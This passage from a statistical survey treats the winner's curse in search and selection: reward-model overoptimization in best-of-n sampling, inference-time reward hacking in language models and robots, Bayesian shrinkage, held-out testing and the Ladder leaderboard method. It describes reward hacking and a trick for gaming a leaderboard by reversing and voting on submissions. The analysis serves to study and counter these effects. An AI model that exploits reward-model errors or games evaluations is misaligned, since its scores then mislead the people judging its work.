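The best-studied case of falling quality comes from language models. In best-of-n sampling, a developer samples n answers to a prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. A reward model is a neural network that developers usually train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Best-of-n sampling is a simple anytime search whose candidates are independent and of one kind. Whether a larger n helps depends only on the shape of r(v).

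Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then picked the answer with the highest proxy score and looked up its gold score.

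The gold score rose at first and then fell as n increased, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used a measure of how far the selection shifts the model's answers from its usual ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

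The formula peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If the peak is at d = 2, for example, n is about 147 there. The gain doesn't fall to zero until d = 4, where n is about 24 million, so the decline is very slow in terms of n. Larger proxies had better coefficients, and more training data led to higher gold scores and less decline.

The first term, αd, has roughly the shape that the normal model predicts, since both d and κ_N grow roughly like the square root of ln n. The second term doesn't fit that model. Gao and colleagues point out that if normal, independent noise were the only problem, the gold score would have to rise with the proxy score. They attribute the decline mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better within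 the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Strong selection then finds answers that are far too long but still score highly.

As with a fixed selection set, rerunning the reward model would not reveal such errors, but the search still selects for them because they differ between candidates.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-N selection can fall short of a good reference policy. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Taking the best of N makes any given answer at most N times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the selected answers is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. The upper bound on the shortfall has two parts. The first falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the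 second is ε√N. The paper also constructs problems in which the shortfall grows like ε√N, up to logarithmic factors.

This is much faster growth than the √(2 ln N) of normal error, and the difference comes from where the errors are. A reward model may have a small average error because it is slightly wrong everywhere, or because it is badly wrong about a few rare answers, as with the scoring bug. Best-of-n sampling with a large n will find those rare answers, so a reward model's average accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough to predict how it will perform under heavy selection.

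Huang and colleagues also ran experiments on questions with answer keys, so they could measure true quality without a second reward model. The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, when the answer each reward model scored highest out of 8,192 was used instead of a single sampled answer.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, school mathematics | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH, harder mathematics |
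|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Only selection with the smallest reward model did worse than no selection, and its result on MMLU is uncertain, with an error margin of 5.5. Selection with the other three still gave a clear benefit on most tests after more than 8,000 candidates. Some of these gains may have been larger with fewer candidates, but selecting from this many did not erase the benefit when the reward model was good enough.

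Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible patterns as n grows: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem rules out any more complicated pattern for any bounded true reward, but that claim is too broad. For example, suppose that an answer is good if its score ranks between the 40th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good answer is 50% for one sample, 67% for three, 7% for 30 and 95% for 3,000. The four patterns are the only possible ones if r(v) changes direction at most once.

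Their experiments show true quality rising and then falling. In one, they made the score equal to true quality except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. In another, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some of these runs, true quality peaked and then declined. In others, the reward model conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best choice was not to select at all.

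More training data for the reward model delays the decline, but with strongly diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to n = 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any n. This peak grew roughly like √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over the whole range.

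The theory behind this fit uses the same bound on a maximum that applies to a search. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the reward model has no information about the others. However many candidates a search scores, the expected true reward of its pick can't exceed that of the best answer in the data. For normal true rewards with standard deviation σ, this limits the gain to about σ√(2 ln 2M). The experiments support slow growth more strongly than they support this exact form. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, whereas √M explained only 80%.

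Robots can also use best-of-n selection, with a verifier that predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the most promising one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation, deliberately introducing errors into the verifier. In one task, a robot had to hand over a soda while the verifier misjudged the positions of objects by about 10 centimetres. Increasing the number of candidate movements from 5 to 75 reduced the success rate from 50% to 10%. In another task, placing a frying pan, the predicted reward rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while the true reward of the same movements fell from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

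Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the effect strongly, and each result is based on ten attempts. Across all 60 cases and three types of verifier error, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect verifier raised it to 49.8%. On average, the faulty verifier still achieved about half of the improvement possible with a perfect one, even though it made results on some tasks much worse.

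## Correcting the score by Bayesian shrinkage

If the user knows roughly how good candidates usually are and how noisy the test is, a short calculation can correct an inflated score without any new measurements.

### The posterior mean

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the user expects of a candidate before testing it. Combining the prior with the candidate's score gives a new distribution, the posterior, whose average is called the posterior mean.

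In the normal model, the prior is the distribution of true quality among candidates, so the posterior mean of a candidate that scored v is the line r(v) derived above:

posterior mean = m + h²(v − m).

Replacing a score with its posterior mean is called shrinkage because it shrinks the candidate's lead over the average. In the example with 100 questions per candidate, h² is 0.16, so if the average candidate gets 70% right, a score of 82.5% shrinks to 72.0%. The posterior is also normal, with variance h²e², so its standard deviation is about 1.8 points.

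### Why the disappointment disappears

Smith and Winkler proposed ranking options by their posterior means and proved that the winner then does not disappoint on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through the proof step by step. Let V stand for all the scores, q_i for the true quality of solution i, and q̂_i for its posterior mean given V. If k is the solution with the highest posterior mean, then

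E[q_k − q̂_k] = E[E[q_k | V] − q̂_k] = E[q̂_k − q̂_k] = 0.

The first step averages over the possible true qualities given the scores, then over the scores. The second step holds because the scores determine which solution k is, and the expected true quality of any particular solution given the scores is its posterior mean.

Choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean does not bring the curse back. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, since the adjusted values are also estimates. But a posterior mean is right on average given the scores, which the user knows when choosing, whereas a raw score is right on average only given the true quality. Posterior means are still biased for a given true quality. A candidate that would truly get 76% right has an average score of 76 but an average posterior mean of only 71.

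*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a second proof, which Smith and Winkler did not give. Let j be the solution that some other rule would pick from the same scores, such as the one with the highest raw score. Then

E[q_k] − E[q_j] = E[q̂_k − q̂_j] ≥ 0,

because k has the highest posterior mean by definition. Choosing by posterior mean therefore gives a true quality at least as high, on average, as any other use of the same scores.

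The anytime guarantee also carries over. Let M_N be the highest posterior mean after N candidates, and let k be the solution that has it. The next score may change the posterior mean of k, but averaged over the possible scores, the new value equals the old one. The new maximum is at least the new value for k, so

E[M_(N+1) | scores so far] ≥ M_N.

By the first proof, M_N is also the expected true quality of the kept solution, so that quality can't fall on average either. If the search scores each candidate once and the candidates are independent given the prior, M_N can't fall even in a single run. M_N can fall if the search scores the incumbent again and the new score is poor.

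These proofs require the right prior and the right error model, but not normal distributions. Nor do they require a list of candidates fixed in advance, as the proof of the curse did. In the example with Cauchy errors, the posterior mean peaks at a score of about 2.5, so a search that ranks by posterior mean ranks a candidate that scored 2.5 above one that scored 100. The expected true quality of its kept solution climbs towards 0.75, whereas under greedy acceptance it falls to 0.06 after a hundred candidates.

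### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all candidates have the same normal prior and equally noisy scores, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so a user can run the search as usual and then shrink the final score.

Shrinkage can change the order of the solutions if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Solution A scores 2.0 with an error of 0.5, and solution B scores 2.5 with an error of 2.

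| | Score | Error | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.5 |

Greedy acceptance would pick B, but B has only a 14% chance of being truly better. B would have to score more than 8 to overtake A.

Shrinkage also prevents the earlier mistake of replacing a carefully measured starting solution with one that did well on a quick test. Suppose the starting solution gets 80% right on a very large test, and challengers average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 20-question test, the standard error is about 10 points and the reliability is 0.19. Even a perfect score shrinks to 76%, so no challenger should replace the starting solution based on such a short test. With 400 questions, a challenger would need to score just over 82% to replace it.

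Different priors can change which solution is chosen even if the noise is equal. If small edits have hardly any effect while the effects of complete rewrites vary a lot, a lead of 5 points from a rewrite may be better evidence of improvement than a lead of 8 from an edit.

### A threshold for accepting changes

In a search that edits its incumbent, the prior describes the gain from a proposed change. Let this gain have mean μ and standard deviation s, and let the measured gain have an independent error with standard deviation e. The posterior mean of the true gain is μ + h²(measured gain − μ), which is positive when

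measured gain > −μe²/s².

Hu and Tang derive this threshold in their Proposition 2. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is optimal only if proposals neither help nor harm on average. If they help on average, the best threshold is negative, so the search should accept some proposals that measured slightly worse than the incumbent.

For harmful proposals, the threshold can be surprisingly high. The table assumes that the average change lowers true quality by 4 points.

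| Spread of true gains (s) | Error in measured gain (e) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, a candidate will almost never measure 16 points better, so the search should in effect stop accepting changes until it has a larger test. The third row has four times as many questions, which lowers the threshold to 4 points. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would require a measured gain of 6.6 points in each of the first two rows, which is too strict for the first and far too lenient for the second.

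Candidates compared with the same incumbent on the same questions share part of their error. Hu and Tang's full rule then shrinks a candidate's lead over the other candidates separately from the group's average gain. It shrinks the average more strongly because shared error does not average out. For example, let μ be −4 and both s and e be 4, with half of the error variance shared. Four candidates have an average measured gain of −2, and the best has +6. The full rule estimates the best candidate's true gain at 1.9 points, while the formula for independent errors gives 1.0.

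Hu and Tang call the rule myopic because it maximizes the expected improvement in one round and ignores the effect on later rounds. The rule also assumes fresh questions. Hu and Tang's version did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs that reused questions.

### Dawid's puzzle

The formula for the posterior mean does not contain N, the number of candidates. A score of 82.5 shrinks to 72.0 whether it belongs to the only candidate or to the best of a hundred, even though the expected inflation of the best score grows with N.

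As the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994, a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the user chose the candidate in advance or because of its score. Non-Bayesian statisticians would insist on a correction for having picked the highest of many scores.

*A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation. Each of 1,000 runs drew ten true values from a standard normal distribution and gave each a score with an error variance of 4. Senn picked one of the ten at random in half of the runs and the one with the highest score in the other half. In theory, true value rises by an average of 0.2 for each extra point of score. Senn found 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. Winners had higher scores, so shrinkage lowered them more, but a winner and a random pick with the same score were equally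 good on average. A search with more candidates therefore gets a larger correction, but only because its winning score is higher.

In a guest post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn later explained why the other candidates don't matter. Someone who knows the prior exactly knows as much about candidates in general as if they had already seen thousands of true values, so nine additional noisy scores add nothing.

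Senn also gives a case in which selection does matter. Suppose a researcher measures one treatment 200 times, splits the results at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group average. The other nine groups are evidence about the same treatment, so a Bayesian can't ignore them. A search would also ignore relevant evidence if it ran one solution with ten random seeds and recorded only the best score.

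García Rasines makes a similar distinction in the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, following Yekutieli. A university that sees only the exam grades of the students it admitted can estimate each student's ability in the usual way. But to estimate the average ability at the school they came from, it has to account for the students it didn't admit.

### How the answer depends on the prior

Users rarely know the average quality of candidates exactly. When they don't, every score is evidence about that average, so the other candidates affect the winner's posterior mean after all. A prior that includes this uncertainty is called hierarchical. Smith and Winkler used one, and Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he, Rogard and Lu independently did the same in a 2007 paper on decision trees.

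Senn's 2008 paper works out an example in which each candidate's prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the error variance is 0.5. The winner scored 3 and the others averaged 1. If the candidates' true qualities are independent, the winner's posterior mean is 2. The table, calculated from Senn's formula, shows what happens if only part of the prior variance comes from differences between candidates and the rest is uncertainty about their common average.

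| Share of variance from differences between candidates | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the candidates hardly differ, a hundred scores averaging about 1 are strong evidence that the winner was lucky. If they differ a lot, the same scores mainly show that the group is better than expected, which raises the winner's estimate too. Having more candidates can therefore raise or lower that estimate.

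Shrinking the winner's score correctly requires the other candidates' scores, so a search should keep the scores of the candidates it rejects. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives the bias from using only the winner's score and ignoring that it won. In one example, ten candidates share half of the variance in their true qualities, but their errors are independent, each with a variance of 4. A winning score of 3.25 shrinks to 0.65 if the user treats it like any other score, but the correct estimate is 0.40. The bias has the opposite sign if candidates share a larger part of their errors than of their qualities, which can happen when they all answer the same questions.

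Dawid later warned, in a comment included in Senn's guest post, that selection can enormously increase how much the result depends on the prior. García Rasines explains why a very wide prior, which people often choose to assume as little as possible, is a strong assumption here. It makes h² nearly 1, so there is almost no shrinkage. That would be right if candidates differed so much that noise rarely affected which one won.

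The normal model shows how much a wrong prior costs. If the user assumes a mean m′ and reliability h′² instead of the true m and h², the winner's posterior mean is too high by an average of

(1 − h′²)(m′ − m) + (h′² − h²) κ_N √(s² + e²).

In the example with 100 candidates and 100 questions each, the raw score is 10.5 points too high. The true qualities have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the user assumes 4 points, the corrected score is still 3.4 points too high, and if the user assumes 1 point, it is 1.4 points too low. Shrinkage with a rough prior is much better than none here, but the remaining bias grows with N unless the assumed variance h′² is right.

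A wrong prior can do more harm when some solutions' scores are noisier than others. Suppose the user knows that the starting solution gets 80% right, tests each challenger on five questions, and uses a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely. A challenger with five correct answers then has a posterior mean of 6/7, or 86%, and replaces the starting solution. If every challenger truly gets 50% right, each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. After 50 challengers, there is an 80% chance that the search has replaced the starting solution with a worse one.

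### Estimating the prior from the candidates

A search that has scored many candidates can estimate the prior from their scores, an approach called empirical Bayes. In the normal model, the average score estimates m, and the variance of the scores minus the error variance estimates s².

Hu and Tang tested this on runs in which language models rewrote their own instructions. They estimated the reliability from the candidates' logged answers and used it to shrink each winner's measured lead over the other candidates in its round. With 16 questions, the unshrunk leads were on average 5.0 points away from the held-out ones, and shrinkage reduced this gap to 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the method works on average, but the reliability estimate from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1.

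Such estimates need many candidates. With ten candidates and a true reliability of 0.5, the scores have a 12% chance of varying less than expected from scoring error alone. The estimate of s² is then zero or negative, and the method treats all candidates as equally good. A typical sampling error in the variance of the ten scores moves the estimated reliability down to about 0.06 or up to about 0.66. With 100 candidates, the range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.56.

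The normal shape of the prior is also an assumption. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studies a method that does without it, using a formula that Robbins first reported in 1956. Let g be the unknown prior density, φ_e the density of a normal error with standard deviation e, and f the density of the scores, so that

f(v) = ∫ g(q) φ_e(v − q) dq.

Differentiating φ_e(v − q) with respect to v multiplies it by (q − v)/e². The derivative f′(v) is therefore f(v) times the average of (q − v)/e² among candidates that scored v. Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

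posterior mean = v + e² f′(v)/f(v).

The prior g no longer appears, so the user needs only the size of the error and the density f of the scores, which the user can estimate from the log. At the highest scores f is falling, so the correction is negative. The faster f falls, the more candidates there are just below v that could have reached it by luck.

With a normal prior, the formula gives the same straight line as before. In one of Efron's examples, the true values come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The formula then subtracts about 1 from every high score, whereas the normal model would subtract more as the score increases.

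To estimate f, Efron fits a smooth curve to a histogram of the scores. This works best with thousands of scores, as in the studies of genetic variants for which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use. In a search with 50 candidates, hardly any other scores lie near the winner's, so the slope there is mostly guesswork and the normal model is probably safer.

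### Outliers and changing proposals

A few very bad candidates can make the normal model shrink scores too little. Suppose 90% of candidates average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the other 10% are broken and average 40%, and the error is still 4.6 points. The broken candidates raise the overall standard deviation of true quality to about 9 points and the reliability from 0.16 to 0.80. A score of 82.5 then shrinks only to 79.4, when it should still shrink to 72.0. The reliability rises because the test easily separates broken candidates from working ones, but the test is no better at ranking the working ones.

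Hu and Tang saw a milder form of this. Occasional disastrous rewrites gave the true gains a long lower tail, and the normal model overestimated the reliability in such cases. Its predictions of the real share of the winner's lead were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of held-out gains.

Shrinkage can also fail when the errors include outliers. If a scoring bug occasionally gives full marks, a user who assumes normal errors will shrink all scores by the same proportion and still pick the solution with the faulty score. Tweedie's formula in the form above doesn't help either, because it also assumes normal errors.

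The quality of proposals can also change during the search. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on a question-classification task 75% to 100% of first-round candidates helped. Later rewrites lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. A prior from the first round is then badly out of date. With s and e both at 4 points, a prior mean of +4 gives an acceptance threshold of −4. If the mean falls to −4 and the search keeps the old threshold, it will accept a change that measured 2 points worse, even though the expected true loss is 3 points. Hu and Tang therefore used a separate pilot run to estimate one prior for the first round and another for later rounds.

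### Corrections without a prior

Some methods, such as conditional inference, need no prior. Conditional inference accounts for the winner having beaten the runner-up. If errors are normal and independent with a known standard deviation e, the winner's score, given the runner-up's, is a normal draw that can't fall below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true quality for which the winner's actual score would be the median of this distribution. The table shows the correction for an error of 4 points.

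| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Points subtracted from the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 10.3 |

The correction is almost zero for a clear winner but becomes very large in a near tie, where confidence intervals built the same way also become very wide. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) therefore proposed a hybrid that limits how wide the interval can get near a tie. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found the hybrid more stable than methods that resample the data, but in the paper's simulations the hybrid's intervals were wider than necessary.

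*Valuing Winners* compares corrections for experiments in which a company tests several versions of a product and adopts the best. It separates three quantities. The selective curse is the winner's score minus its own true value, which is the same as inflation. The global curse is the winner's score minus the true value of the best option. Regret is what the company loses by not choosing the best option. They satisfy

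selective curse − global curse = regret.

For example, if the winner scored 74 but is truly worth 68, and the best option is worth 72, the selective curse is 6, the global curse is 2 and the regret is 4.

Berman and colleagues found that the best method depends on which of these the user wants to reduce and on how much the options differ, measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes. The comparison includes cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data, estimates its value on another, and then swaps the parts. It also includes the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much picking the winner inflates its score.

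| Difference between options | Least selective bias | Least global bias | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Any method |
| Small (0.2) | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected scores |
| Large (0.8) | Uncorrected scores | Uncorrected scores | Uncorrected scores |

Choosing by uncorrected scores gives the lowest regret because it uses all the data. Cross-fitting uses only part of the data to choose, so it picks the wrong option more often. A search with equally noisy scores can choose its solution with all the data and correct only the score it reports.

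Removing bias can also make an estimate noisier. Berman and colleagues give the example of a company with a well-tested product version that wants to know whether a new one is worth the cost of switching. A bias correction might add so much variance that the company can no longer tell, even if the new version is better.

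## Correcting by fresh measurement and stricter replacement rules

Shrinkage relies on assumptions about the candidates and the noise. A user with more test items can instead measure the final solution again, which requires no prior.

### One held-out score

If the user scores the incumbent once on a held-out set after the search ends, its score is right on average, because the search didn't use those items to choose it. This holds however many candidates the search tried and however it generated them.

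If a solution's true success rate is p, its score on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 600, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 points in each direction.

To estimate how much the search gained, the user should score the starting solution on the same items. Only items that one solution gets right and the other gets wrong then affect the estimate. If these make up 20% of the 600 items and the true gain is from 75% to 80%, the estimated gain has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if each solution were scored on a separate sample of 600 items.

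Held-out testing corrects the reported score but doesn't change which solution the search returns. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and 100 questions each, a held-out test would correct the winner's lead over the average candidate from 12.5 points to about 2.0. The user would still have that solution rather than the best of the 100, which leads the average by about 5.0 points.

A disappointed user may run the search again and keep whichever result has the better held-out score. The held-out set then becomes a selection set. If ten runs end with equally good solutions and their errors on 600 items are independent, the highest held-out score will be about 2.5 points too high.

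### Rescoring the leading candidates

To improve the choice as well, the user can remeasure the m highest-scoring candidates on fresh items and keep the one with the highest new score. These candidates' old scores are all inflated, but their new scores are unbiased until the user selects on them. Choosing the highest new score brings back the optimizer's curse in a milder form, because there are only m candidates and the second test can be longer.

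The table compares ways to allocate 20,000 answers in the same example, where true qualities have a standard deviation of 2 points and each candidate answers its own random questions. The figures come from the normal model and are approximate in the rows with a second round. True quality is in points above the average candidate.

| First round | Second round | True quality of the choice | Inflation of its latest score |
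|---|---|---|---|
| 200 candidates, 100 questions each | None | 2.2 | 11.5 |
| 30 candidates, 667 questions each | None | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 candidates, 100 questions each | Best 2, 5,000 questions each | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 100 candidates, 100 questions each | Best 10, 1,000 questions each | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 50 candidates, 100 questions each | Best 10, 1,500 questions each | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Without a second round, the best plan is to test about 30 candidates thoroughly. Rescoring ten candidates in a second round does better, because the search can reject most candidates after a short test. The exact split matters little, since starting with 50 candidates works almost as well as starting with 100. Rescoring only two works poorly because the first test is too unreliable to put the best candidates in the top two.

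The best split between candidates and test items also depends on what else costs money. If every candidate requires a training run, it makes sense to test fewer candidates on more items. In a search that builds on its incumbent, a longer test leaves less money for new proposals. Hu and Tang saw this trade-off in GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for language models. With the same budget, testing on 16 items allowed about ten times as much search as testing on 256, and the final solutions were about equally good. Rescoring at the end can't recover the better solutions that a search might have found if it hadn't built on a lucky incumbent.

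After rescoring, an unbiased report needs a third set of items. When items are scarce, the user can split one set repeatedly instead. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze the shortlist when the search ends, then randomly split items that the search never used into two halves. They use one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the results over ten such splits.

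Their method estimates how well a selection rule performs, which may differ from the quality of the solution the user keeps. In the main experiments, the rule gives a candidate only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 10 points lower, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average quality. The highest score on the full set of items exceeded the rule's performance by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. Much of that gap arises because the highest score describes a single candidate, while the rule's performance is close to an average over the shortlist. The highest score differed by only 0.22 points from the top-scoring candidate's quality on fresh data.

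### Errors that fresh items do not remove

Fresh questions average out the luck of which questions were drawn, but not a judge's consistent bias. If a judge favours long answers, an instruction that makes a language model write at length will get the same undeserved bonus on every new question.

In the running example, suppose the judge's bias also varies between candidates, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 100 candidates then scores 13.5 points above the average. Of this lead, 9.8 points come from luck with the questions, 1.9 from the judge's bias and 1.9 from real quality. On fresh questions with the same judge, the lead falls to 3.7 points, and half of that still comes from the judge's bias.

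A larger selection set increases the inflation that comes from the judge's bias. With 10,000 questions per candidate, luck contributes almost nothing to the winner's lead, which consists of about 3.5 points of quality and 3.5 points of bias. The search finds a better solution because it measures small differences more precisely, but it also selects more strongly for whatever the judge overrates.

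In best-of-n sampling, rescoring with the same reward model only reproduces its errors. The user needs a different source of evidence, such as answer keys or human ratings. A second reward model helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's biases.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study a related problem in choosing treatments, prices or placements for individual people. The data show what happened under the decision each person received, but not what would have happened under another. Analysts therefore often train a model to predict the missing outcomes, choose the decisions with the best predictions, and use those predictions to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used a model to evaluate their decisions this way.

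A common defence is to train one model for choosing and another, on separate data, for evaluating. Let R be the error of the evaluating model. The estimated value of the chosen decisions then averages

true value + average R over the chosen decisions.

Splitting the data makes the second model's random errors independent of the choice, so they cancel on average. But if both models make the same systematic error, choosing by the first model's scores favors solutions that the error overrates, and the second model overrates them too.

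Bastani and colleagues give an example in which a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99 and then falls to zero at 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to data from doses spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6, but it leads the analyst to choose a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the real benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because a second large sample gives the same line.

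Using the right kind of model is not enough either. In the second example, almost everyone in the data went to the same one of two cities, and a personal trait improves job prospects equally in both. The data can hardly show whether the trait helps everywhere or only in the common city. Ridge regression, which keeps a model's coefficients small to stabilize them, divides the effect equally between these two explanations. The model then predicts a nonexistent gain from matching people to cities. Models trained on separate samples make the same mistake.

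They also simulated placing refugees in 43 American locations, with job prospects constructed so that no placement plan could raise overall employment. Using an earlier study's prediction and evaluation method, they still obtained an apparent gain of about 60%. This doesn't show that real placement programmes fail. Because the simulation reused the original model or refitted it to resampled data, the evidence against complete splitting comes from the two worked examples.

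A search avoids this problem if it can run its solutions on fresh questions with known answers, because it then observes the outcomes directly. The problem returns if the search relies on a learned judge or simulator instead.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A held-out set stays unbiased only while its scores have no influence on the search. Each time the user changes something in response to a held-out score, which statisticians call adaptive use, the next solution depends a little on the held-out items.

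Suppose, as an extreme case, that a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no items whose answers are coin flips, so no one can truly do better than 50%. A contestant who submits 1,000 random sets of answers and keeps the best can expect a score of about 55%. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes how the contestant can score about 80% by reversing every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each item.

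The trick works because each guess, after any reversal, is right on about 51.3% of these particular items, and combining a thousand such votes amplifies the small advantage. In general, k guesses on n items bring the combined score to about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The error therefore grows roughly like √(k/n) at first, whereas choosing the best of k fixed solutions gives an error of order √((log k)/n).

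An ordinary search that combines features of high-scoring candidates uses the same information as one designed to cheat. *The Generic Holdout* summarizes the theory by how many questions an analyst can safely ask of n data points. That number can grow exponentially with n if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but it grows only in proportion to n if the analyst naively bases new questions on earlier answers.

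### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a way to reveal less score information in machine-learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method stores the best score released so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a margin η, the method releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

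For example, suppose the margin is 2 points and the released score is 70. A submission that scores 71.5 gets back 70, so the contestant learns only that the submission wasn't much better. A submission that scores 72.6 gets back 72, which becomes the new score to beat.

Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any time, between the released score and the true quality of the best submission so far. With n items and k submissions, a suitable margin keeps this error, with high probability, to the order of

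(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The proof counts what a contestant could possibly learn. For any fixed strategy, the next submission depends only on the scores released so far. The released score can rise only about 1/η times, because every rise is at least about η and scores can't exceed 1. To describe everything the contestant has seen after t rounds, it is enough to list the rounds in which the score rose and the new values. This takes at most

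B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η)

bits, so there are at most 2^B possible histories. The strategy can therefore lead to at most 2^B different submissions, and this list does not depend on the held-out data.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the score of one fixed submission is off by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to at least one submission on the list is at most 2^B times that bound. It is small if ε²n is somewhat larger than B, which is roughly (1/η) log(t/η). The total error is at most ε + η. Setting ε = η gives η³ of order log(kn)/n, so the error bound is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

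The guarantee depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions, but it is weak for sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 25 points. Zheng suggests 1,000 items for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01, but he leaves out constants and logarithms. When these are included, his theorem requires about 25,000 items for a precision of 0.1 with 1,000 submissions. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

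Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even if the submissions are fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) narrows the gap to this bound with a randomized version of the Ladder whose error shrinks like 1/n^0.4. It also shows that methods which always release a value close to the measured score, as the original Ladder does, can't improve on 1/n^(1/3).

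A suitable margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that doesn't require one. It releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the two submissions. This test is lenient, roughly equivalent to a one-sided significance test at the 15% level.

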